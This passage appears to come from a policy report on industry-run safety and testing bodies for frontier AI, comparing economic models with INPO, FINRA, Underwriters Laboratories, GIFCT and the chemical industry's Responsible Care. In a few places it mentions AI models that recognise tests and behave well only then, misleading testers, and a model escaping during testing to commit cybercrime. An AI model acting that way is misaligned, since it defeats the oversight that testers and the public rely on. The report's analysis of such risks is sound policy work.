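Developers that pick their own evaluators can look for friendly ones. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice in three stages. The owner of a product picks a certifier, knowing how sympathetic each one is to owners. The certifier examines the product, decides whether to endorse it, and may demand changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users. The owner therefore wants the most lenient certifier that users will still believe.

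Suppose users think a new AI model has a 60% chance of being safe. A safe model is worth 10 to them, and an unsafe one is worth -30. Every certifier passes all safe models, but lenient ones also pass some unsafe ones. Users will accept a certifier that passes up to half of unsafe models, because at that rate their expected gain and expected loss are both 6. The developer picks the most lenient certifier users will accept and has an 80% chance of approval, compared with 60% from one that rejects every unsafe model. If the developer had a better reputation and users initially thought the model had a 70% chance of being safe, they would accept a certifier that passed up to 78% of unsafe models.

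One of Lerner and Tirole's main results is that more attractive products get friendlier certification. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found the same pattern among real standard-setting bodies, with better standards tending to go through bodies friendlier to their sponsors. A developer's choice of a lenient evaluator is therefore weak evidence that it has something to hide.

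Lerner and Tirole are also sceptical of regulation, finding that it can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive products and that partial regulation makes things worse for attractive ones. But users in their model decide based only on what they expect to gain themselves. If 20 of the 30 in harm in the example fell on strangers, users would count only the other 10, and would accept a certifier that passed every unsafe AI model. Most of the dangers that frontier safety tests look for, such as help with a pathogen, would fall largely on strangers.

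A single shared body would prevent this kind of shopping, provided that developers could not leave and set up a friendlier one.

### Rules that small rivals can't afford

Members may also want rules that are too strict. Since the fixed costs of compliance are hardest for small companies to afford, large members may vote for an expensive rule to get rid of competitors. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

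Suppose a new testing rule costs each developer $6 million a year. Five small developers, each with revenue of $50 million, can't afford it and close. Half of their customers' spending moves to three large developers, which keep 40% of it as profit. Each large developer gains about $16.7 million and pays $6 million, so it votes for the rule even if the tests are useless. If only one small developer closed, each large developer would gain about $3.3 million, less than the rule costs, and would vote against it.

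Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of plans to slow AI development also worry that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. But an expensive rule may still be a good one, since small developers can also train dangerous models. A rule is more suspicious if its cost has little to do with how capable the model is, or if large members exempt things that only they do, such as running powerful models internally for months before release.

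### Insurance as a reason to join

Trout proposes compulsory insurance to get developers into a shared body and make them pay for carelessness. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but he says the company didn't fund the research.

Trout's argument starts from nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators in each country turned against the whole industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Trout expects a serious AI accident to have the same effect. His example is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's models did something similar to Hugging Face in July 2026, although Trout counts only accidents that cost more than $100 million as catastrophes.

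Trout thinks voluntary care falls short partly because developers free ride and partly because they race for customers. A developer that stops its model from inventing facts wins business, so it will spend money on that. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins very little business, and a start-up that is losing money worries more about falling behind. Trout's evidence is suggestive at best. He cites press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority, but the survey measures opinion rather than what companies spend.

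Even well-intentioned developers could release a dangerous model, because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one will make that mistake is about 40%. A joint decision would lower that chance, but if the shared body made the mistake, all ten developers would make it.

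Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be a start but has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects American nuclear plants and grades their operators. The industry's own insurer sells only to INPO members and uses the inspections to set premiums, and a federal regulator can revoke an operator's licence. The Forum, by contrast, only gives advice. Trout doubts that developers would build something like INPO unprompted, because they distrust each other, worry about competition law and disagree about the risks.

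An insurance mandate could provide the incentive. Trout would apply it only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes, with each developer carrying at least about $2 billion of cover. He would also bar "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If the law allowed captives, the largest developers would insure themselves and avoid outside scrutiny, while smaller ones might be unable to get cover.

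Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. A 25% discount for passing the shared body's tests would be worth $4.5–7.5 million a year, about as much as a basic set of tests and an audit, so the discount could pay for much of a developer's testing. But Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide cover above $500 million. He would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover at a higher price if they don't.

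A mutual is also run by its members, so it could become lax too. The main difference is that its members pay for each other's accidents. If a careless member of a five-member mutual causes a $2 billion claim and the members share it equally, each pays $400 million, which gives the other four a strong reason to vote for inspections. But the careless member has less reason to take care, because without insurance it might have had to pay the full $2 billion. Insurance reduces harm only if the inspections prevent more harm than this weaker incentive causes. Trout finds that mutuals tend to prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers.

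Where courts judge negligence by industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit the claims it pays by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers rules that make developers liable even when they weren't careless.

### Pricing a risk with almost no history

Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, and frontier AI developers have had very few. Suppose five developers have each gone three years without a catastrophe, or 15 company-years in total. Even if each company's true risk were 18% a year, a record that clean would still occur about one time in 20. A fair premium on a $2 billion policy could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $360 million a year. The record also doesn't show which of the five is the most dangerous.

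Trout answers with the history of other unusual risks. Two large cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion, yet claims used up only 32.4% of American cyber premiums that year. Life insurers, who plan for pandemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers, who had not thought about pandemics, lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they know about, even with poor data, but do very badly with one they haven't imagined.

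This history helps Trout's case less than it seems to. He acknowledges that cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding or capping the worst catastrophes, which his mandate would make insurers cover. The history also concerns whole markets, and he concedes that a profitable market reveals little about whether insurers can tell a careful customer from a careless one. A shared body needs insurers to make that distinction, because a developer that pays the same premium however it behaves has no financial reason to improve. Insurers could still use the useful but crude tools of refusing cover to a developer without certain safeguards and charging more to companies that operate on a larger scale.

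*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI agents are becoming harder to insure. The length of task that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so a pricing model built on past losses is always out of date. The paper suggests using test scores in place of the missing loss data, and covering the worst catastrophes with government backstops as well as a possible developers' mutual.

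Test scores are probably the best information available to the insurer, but using them makes the argument somewhat circular. The insurer is supposed to make the shared body's tests matter to developers, yet it needs those tests to set its prices. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the insurer will give a discount to a dangerous developer. Insurance can give developers a reason to join and fund a testing body, but the tests have to be good already.

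### What to look for

These theories make different predictions about real shared bodies.

| Theory | Who joins | Do members improve faster than outsiders? | If the government threat fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Large companies first | Yes, since outsiders rely on them | Small members leave |
| Adverse selection | Careless companies, if the body checks little | No, and they may do worse | Little change |
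| Lax enforcement (DeMarzo and colleagues) | Companies that prefer the body to government inspectors | Only while the threat is believable | Members stay, but investigations become rarer |
| Lenient certifiers (Lerner and Tirole) | Companies that need an endorsement | Only as far as users demand it | Little change |
| Raising rivals' costs | Large companies, and small ones only if they must | Hard to tell, because small competitors close | Costly rules survive if customers still insist on them |
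| Compulsory mutual (Trout) | Every company the law covers | Yes, if premiums follow risk | Careful members leave first if the law lapses |

Membership numbers alone can't show which of these explanations is right. A body whose enforcement has become lax could keep all its members and even attract new ones, so it is better to count investigations and penalties. Comparing members with outsiders can also mislead, because large and careful companies may join first and look safer than the rest even if the body does nothing. A fairer test is whether a company improves faster after joining than it did before, and faster than similar companies that stayed out.

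## Case histories of shared bodies in other industries

American nuclear operators, stockbrokers, makers of electrical goods and internet platforms have all handed some of their safety testing or rule-writing to a shared organisation. The histories of these four organisations show how a shared body can become strict or lax, and why companies put up with it. They can't show how often either happens, because all four bodies have lasted, and one that collapsed quickly would have left little to study.

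### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but damaged the reputation of every company that owned a reactor. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) reports that American utilities ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97, losing billions of dollars. Rising building costs and slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected also contributed to the cancellations.

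The industry opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. One of INPO's leaders recalls, in a transcript from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that by April and May many in the industry already wanted "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety".

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, and it watches people work as well as reading records. Members help develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes a data system that lets an operator compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry. This probably helps small operators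 most, because a company with one reactor has no others of its own to compare it with.

Plants keep running during an inspection, so it takes staff time but doesn't reduce the operator's sales. The operator still manages its own plant, decides how to fix the problems that inspectors find, and remains accountable to the NRC for its licence.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each nuclear plant from 1, the best, to 5. Its reports are confidential, which makes people more willing to admit mistakes. But INPO shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues who know its grade. A bad grade also raises the plant's insurance premium.

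Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, attributes the industry's quick response in 1979 to the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every other reactor owner has to contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known history of INPO, Rees describes the industry's self-regulation as "communitarian" and considers its success surprising.

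Peer pressure did not always work by itself. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, drew up a recovery plan, but INPO thought it did not address the real problem, the company's senior management. In early 1988 INPO's president wrote to Philadelphia Electric's board to say so, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The plant restarted in 1989. INPO gave a diagnosis that the regulator might have hesitated to give, but the company acted on it only when its plant was closed and losing money.

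INPO's board is made up of executives from the utilities it inspects. When the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described it, the board had 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, and the members elected it every year. The model by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty would predict lax enforcement from such a body, and according to CSIS some members did challenge INPO during its first five years. But a review by senior executives then gave INPO more authority. Unlike the agents in that model, nuclear operators suffer from each other's accidents, so a chief executive has good reason to vote for tough inspections of other utilities and to accept them at their own.

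American reactors became much safer and more reliable after 1979. They ran at less than 60% of their capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90% since the early 2000s, while automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor per year to less than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but how much is hard to know, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and from the late 1990s competition in electricity markets rewarded owners who kept their reactors running. INPO has also missed serious problems. Neither it nor the NRC caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a thin inner lining.

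INPO has always had a regulator behind it. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had sometimes skipped a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The two have since become closer, and they co-wrote the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019). E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the NRC now plans to inspect plants less often. The NRC's Ho Nieh has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. A former NRC official told E&E News that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. Nieh's argument is risky if the industry's safety culture depends partly on fear of NRC inspectors, as the Peach Bottom case suggests.

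Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the US belongs to INPO. In about 2010 it had roughly 400 staff and an annual budget of about $100 million from members' dues, or about $1 million per reactor. A large reactor sells that much electricity in about a day at $40 per megawatt-hour.

### Stockbrokers

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate financial markets. The SEC couldn't watch thousands of small brokers by itself, so a 1938 law let brokers police each other under SEC supervision. They founded an association the next year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA.

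FINRA writes rules, sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms and punishes offenders. Firms keep their own compliance departments and make their own business decisions. The SEC must approve nearly all of FINRA's rules and also examines FINRA itself. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). In 2025 it conducted 970 risk-based examinations of members, or about one for every three firms, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations that began with a specific concern. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235, but suspended only four firms and expelled one.

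FINRA can punish a person without closing the firm that employs them, and someone whose career is at stake has a strong reason to obey. The AI industry has no equivalent, because nobody needs a licence to train a model. Expelling a firm has become harder since a federal appeals court found in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

FINRA's members pay for nearly all of its work, mostly through fees on their revenue, trading and number of registered staff. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) plans operating expenses of $1,224 million, about 10% less than the year before, and cuts budgeted staff from 4,382 to 3,812. High trading volumes have brought in more money than FINRA needs, and it returned $50 million of members' 2024 fees and $100 million of their 2025 fees.

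Fines fund very little of FINRA's budget. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The board or its finance committee must approve every use of the money, and FINRA may not consider fines when it sets staff pay. Inspectors therefore gain nothing from punishing a firm unfairly, but the fines also give them no reason to look harder for offences.

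FINRA gives small firms some protection. Its minimum annual fee is $1,200 (Barnes, 2026, *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*), and it reserves board seats for small, mid-size and large firms. Even so, its membership has fallen from about 5,000 firms when it began to 3,200 now. When FINRA released its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026), its chief economist, Jonathan Sokobin, said the industry was gaining professionals while concentrating in fewer firms (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Compliance costs may have pushed some small brokers out. But commissions have fallen sharply over the same years, and many brokers have moved to investment advice, which FINRA does not oversee.

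The clearest example of lax enforcement is FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had great influence over it. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and separated its regulatory work from running the market. The SEC could correct the problem because it had legal power over the association, but it took outsiders with public price data to notice it.

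Enforcement has become less frequent again. *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that FINRA's disciplinary cases fell by 22% in 2025, from 552 to 431, and links the fall to the Trump administration's retreat from regulation. That fits the prediction that a members' body investigates less when the threat of government intervention fades. But the number of cases has been falling for about a decade, under presidents of both parties, and FINRA says it is helping more firms fix problems informally before disciplinary action is needed. The number of cases alone doesn't show whether firms are behaving better or FINRA has become more lenient.

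### Electrical goods

In 1893 Chicago hosted a world's fair full of electric lights, and insurers feared that the wiring would start a fire. They brought in a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to examine it. A year later, Merrill used money from the insurers to open the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) saved both insurers and manufacturers money. An insurer that covers a shop needs to know whether its lamps are safe, but it would be wasteful for a hundred insurers to each test the same lamp. Manufacturers wanted one certificate that every insurer and city inspector would accept. Insurers funded UL at first, but within about 20 years manufacturers' fees covered its costs.

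UL ran tests and also wrote standards, beginning with one for fire doors in 1903. Manufacturers kept control of design, and they could sell a product without UL's mark wherever no law, insurer or retailer required it. UL's main sanction is to withdraw the mark, which can shut a product out of most shops and building projects. It cannot fine anyone. Its inspectors also visit factories to check that the goods being made still match the sample UL tested.

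A dishonest manufacturer could get around this. Federal Pacific Electric made circuit breakers, the switches that cut off the current when a circuit overloads, for millions of American homes. In 1980 its parent company disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL's approval through deceptive practices. Unlike a circuit breaker, an AI model that can detect when it is being tested could mislead a shared tester even if its developer were completely honest.

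Until 1988, federal workplace rules named UL as one of two examples of an acceptable testing laboratory. That year the workplace safety agency, OSHA, opened the system to any laboratory that met its requirements, and about 20 now have its approval. Manufacturers can choose between them on price and speed, which could encourage the shopping for lenient certifiers that Lerner and Tirole describe. But the laboratories mostly test against the same standards, many of which UL wrote, so they can't attract customers by openly offering an easier one. OSHA also audits the laboratories and can withdraw its approval, though a laboratory could still be generous in borderline cases.

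In 2012 UL moved its testing into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which listed on the stock market in 2024. A separate nonprofit writes the standards, but it kept a controlling stake in the company. UL Solutions had revenue of about $2.9 billion in 2024, about 15,000 staff and about 80,000 customers. Customers pay for each product tested, so certification costs a small manufacturer with a short production run more per item than it costs a large one.

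Nobody can say with much confidence how many fires UL prevented, because building codes, smoke alarms and better materials spread over the same decades, and the codes often rely on UL's standards. Manufacturers kept paying for UL certification when they could have gone to a competitor and, in many cases, when no law required it. This is some indirect evidence that UL prevented fires, but it mainly shows that the mark helps to sell products.

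### Terrorist content online

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Khaleej Times reports that they acted under pressure from American and European governments. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook, and copies spread quickly across other platforms. The founders then turned GIFCT into an independent nonprofit with its own staff.

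GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of "hashes", numerical fingerprints of images, videos and documents. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash if the video meets GIFCT's common definition. Other members compare new uploads with the database and decide for themselves whether to remove any matches. Nobody can rebuild a video from its hash, and the database contains no information about users, so members can warn each other without sharing the video or user data.

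Members therefore delegate storing hashes and defining what may go in, but keep their own rules on what users may post. The common definition at first covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT extended it in 2019 to footage that attackers film themselves, and in 2021 to manifestos and some propaganda. In the Combating Terrorism Center's interview *A View from the CT Foxhole*, GIFCT's director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, describes the consensus on harms as hard won. Members could reach it partly because they only had to agree on the worst material.

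GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 39 members, up from four at the start. Seven joined in 2025, including the AI developer Anthropic. The database holds about 2.4 million hashes (digital fingerprints) of roughly 408,000 distinct items. Sharing hashes is very cheap. Of the $3.2 million GIFCT spent in 2025, only about $216,000 went on the database and GIFCT's emergency response system. The companies on the board used to supply most of the money, but GIFCT introduced compulsory dues for all members in 2025.

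Applicants to GIFCT must meet six conditions, including a public ban on terrorist activity, regular transparency reports and a commitment to human rights. GIFCT helps small companies meet these conditions for free, and in 2025 three platforms published their first transparency reports while working with its advisers. GIFCT may influence companies most before they join, because it has few ways to punish them once they are members.

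The conditions also keep some platforms away. In its *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee notes that the newest members were not platforms with a lot of terrorist content, and that many riskier platforms may not want to join. This is the opposite of adverse selection, since the careless companies appear not to want membership, perhaps because their users don't care whether they have it.

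A large member can also leave. X, formerly Twitter, ended its membership in 2025. Fink says X wanted to concentrate on its internal safety work, but Khaleej Times cites a Sunday Times report that X had stopped paying its full contribution, let banned extremists return and cut much of its moderation team. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* argues that X's owner, Elon Musk, uses the platform for political ends as well as profit. If so, a shared body that appeals to its members' commercial interest could do little to keep X in.

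Critics have doubted GIFCT's independence since its early years. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on its board, and the other members elect up to two more companies each year, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. Governments and civil society groups sit on the advisory committee, but the board can ignore the committee's advice if it gives reasons. The board also has a say in who joins. It turned away TikTok, which competes directly with YouTube and Meta's Instagram, before admitting it in 2025. Fink says TikTok worked with GIFCT's staff until it met all the conditions. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check whether the board first refused TikTok because of safety or competition.

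Civil society groups worry instead that GIFCT may remove too much. In July 2020 a group of organisations wrote to its first director about "extra-legal censorship" by governments on its advisory committee, in a letter published by CDT (2020). Human Rights Watch's *Tech Firms Counterterrorism Forum Threatens Rights* (2020) adds that GIFCT's structure marginalises civil society and that its work lacks transparency. Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, warns of unaccountable cartels that set the limits of public debate, although she thinks collaboration between platforms can also do good. GIFCT's figures give the critics some support. Members have left feedback on only about 2% of hashes, so if one company labels a video wrongly, others are unlikely to correct it. Nearly all the feedback agrees with the labels, which is mildly reassuring.

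GIFCT's published figures measure activity more than results. GIFCT activated its emergency system 14 times in 2025, after members shared information on 113 violent incidents. It is much harder to establish how much sooner members removed the footage as a result, since each platform would have removed some of it anyway.

### Which factor explains which outcome

The four bodies differ enormously in what they cost each company.

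| Body | Members or customers | Yearly spending | Average cost | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | All US reactor operators | About $100 million (around 2010) | About $1 million per reactor | Pressure on the company's board, and higher insurance premiums |
| FINRA | About 3,200 firms | $1,224 million (2026 budget) | About $380,000 per firm | Expulsion from the industry |
| UL Solutions | About 80,000 customers | About $2.9 billion in revenue (2024) | About $36,000 per customer | Loss of the mark |
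| GIFCT | 39 platforms | $3.2 million (2025) | About $83,000 per member | Loss of membership |

Cost savings best explain UL's success. One test replaced many, which saved insurers and manufacturers a lot of money whether or not they cared about the industry's reputation. The savings also explain why competition changed UL without destroying the system. Manufacturers wanted a certificate that everyone accepted and didn't much mind who issued it.

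The saving hardly mattered to nuclear operators, since a year of INPO costs about as much as a reactor earns in a day. They feared common risk far more, but company-specific risk determined how INPO works. Most of what can go wrong at a plant depends on its managers, equipment and habits, so INPO sends people to inspect each plant. Operators could accept very intrusive inspections at little commercial cost because few have to fear a competitor's inspectors and a visit doesn't stop production.

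Firm size is the most important of the four factors in FINRA's case. A firm with ten brokers can't design its own exams or surveillance, and a large bank doesn't want to pay for a small firm that cheats. Fees that rise with revenue make the system affordable for small firms, and compulsory membership stops large ones from leaving over the fees. The law requiring membership matters even more than size, because without it the firms most in need of supervision would have the best reason to stay out.

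GIFCT grew because members can keep their own content rules, which allows companies as different as Airbnb, Discord and Microsoft to belong. The same flexibility makes it weak, since it cannot stop a member from leaving or require one to remove a video.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

FINRA can expel a firm and still supervise more than 3,000 others. A shared body for AI might have five members, and if it expelled the largest it would lose much of its budget and its view of some of the most capable models. The largest member could therefore threaten to leave, as X eventually did. Small numbers also help, because five developers can easily see which of them isn't paying or cooperating, and each bears a bigger share of the damage from an accident than one broker among thousands. INPO is a closer match than FINRA on this point, although some American policymakers now want to copy FINRA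 for AI.

Frontier AI also changes much faster than any of these industries did. Most American reactors date from the 1970s and 1980s, so an engineer who learned to inspect one in 1990 can still use much of that knowledge. UL's standard for a fire door can last for decades with occasional revisions. AISI's Zero Energy network was too easy for OpenAI's newest models from the start. A shared body with a fixed set of tests would soon be certifying models with tests that no longer distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

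The older bodies could usually rely on agreed ways of measuring what they cared about. UL can set fire to a door and time how long it holds, and a FINRA examiner can compare a firm's capital with the legal minimum. AI testers have no agreed measure, because a result can depend on the computing budget or on whether the model recognises the test. INPO is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because it too had to develop its inspection methods after it opened. But it could hire people who had run reactors for years and had a fairly good idea of what a well-run plant looked like, whereas nobody has comparable experience with an AI model more capable than any before it.

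Protecting secrets is probably the hardest part for AI developers to copy. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would win customers from it. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. If a shared testing body borrowed inspectors from its members, as INPO does, each developer would get a close look at the others' unreleased models. GIFCT avoids this problem by sharing only fingerprints, which could work for some dangerous requests or stolen accounts, but nobody can test a model from a fingerprint. FINRA employs its own examiners. An AI testing body could do the same, but it would also need rules on where its staff may work next, because their knowledge of an unreleased model would be worth far more to a competitor than what a FINRA examiner learns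 from one broker's records.

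## Statistical studies and field experiments on industry programmes and auditors

Case histories can't show what would have happened without the shared body, but data from the American chemical industry come closer to doing so. The industry's trade association ran a safety programme that most chemical companies never joined, and federal law requires both members and non-members to report how much toxic material they release.

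### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

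Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to follow the practices but did not have to achieve specific results, so a company had to run a waste-reduction programme but could choose its own target. AI developers have similar freedom when they set the thresholds in their safety frameworks. Each chemical company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a member for falling short in the programme's first decade.

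King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted the emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the normal level for a plant of its size and type.

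Large companies were much more likely to join. The estimates imply that an otherwise average company with 1,400 employees had about a 10% chance of belonging in 1990, compared with 3% for one with 140. Well-known companies also joined more often. Large and well-known companies lose the most when the whole industry has a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join, possibly because membership could help them argue in court that they had followed accepted practice.

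Before the programme began, members and non-members were cutting their emissions at similar rates. After 1990 the non-members sped up their yearly cuts by about 11 percentage points, and the members by only about 2. Members kept cutting their emissions, and the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but joining didn't seem to help. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that stayed out. Among members and non-members alike, a company ten times as large as another cut its emissions about 5 percentage points a year faster, perhaps because pollution control is cheaper per unit at scale.

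When King and Lenox looked only at the years after 1990 and compared each company with itself over time, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left in those years. The before-and-after difference remained significant. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but less sure that it slowed them down.

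A bigger problem is that the members chose to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To predict whether a plant's owner would join, they relied partly on the characteristics of the owner's other plants. Suppose local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes membership worthwhile for Dow. Dow's Louisiana plant then joins too, for reasons that have little to do with its own pollution.

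By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. One explanation is that companies relaxed once membership protected them from criticism. The exact figure is uncertain, though. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by the same economists, covered fewer plants and found increases of 7–9% in pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

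The record on accidents is better. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe earlier research that found members had significantly fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001. They found no such advantage between 1995 and 2010, possibly because the rest of the industry had caught up. They also suggest that every company has its own reasons to follow safety rules. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By the same logic, a voluntary code might help AI developers protect their models from theft, which would hurt them directly, but do much less to stop models from helping someone make a pathogen.

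### Adding outside certification

Critics attacked the self-grading from early on. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, phoned 192 Responsible Care facilities and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other members in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

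In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outsiders. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it answered King and Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. Certification became mandatory in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round and must renew it every three years.

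*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, began requiring third-party certification. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the requirement had no discernible effect on emissions. An earlier draft (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reported that members' plants polluted more than other plants throughout. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 facilities. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). The improvements the council publishes compare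 members with their own record since 2017, so they can't show whether the audits made a difference.

One possible reason for the failure is that the certifiers examined management systems, and a company can have excellent procedures and still run a dirty plant. Similarly, a well-run AI developer can release a dangerous model. A lack of outside pressure may also have contributed. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with a threat from government or campaigners, but certification supplied at most the checks.

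Outside certification sometimes helps. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved. A certifier's strictness may depend on who hires it, which none of the Responsible Care studies could test.

### The Gujarat auditor experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to commission a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules include safeguards: audit teams need recertification every two years, an audit firm can audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its licence.

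*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around two large cities to a new audit system for two years. Each plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least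 accurate earned about $700. The researchers also repeated measurements at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, to compare how honest the reports were under the two systems.

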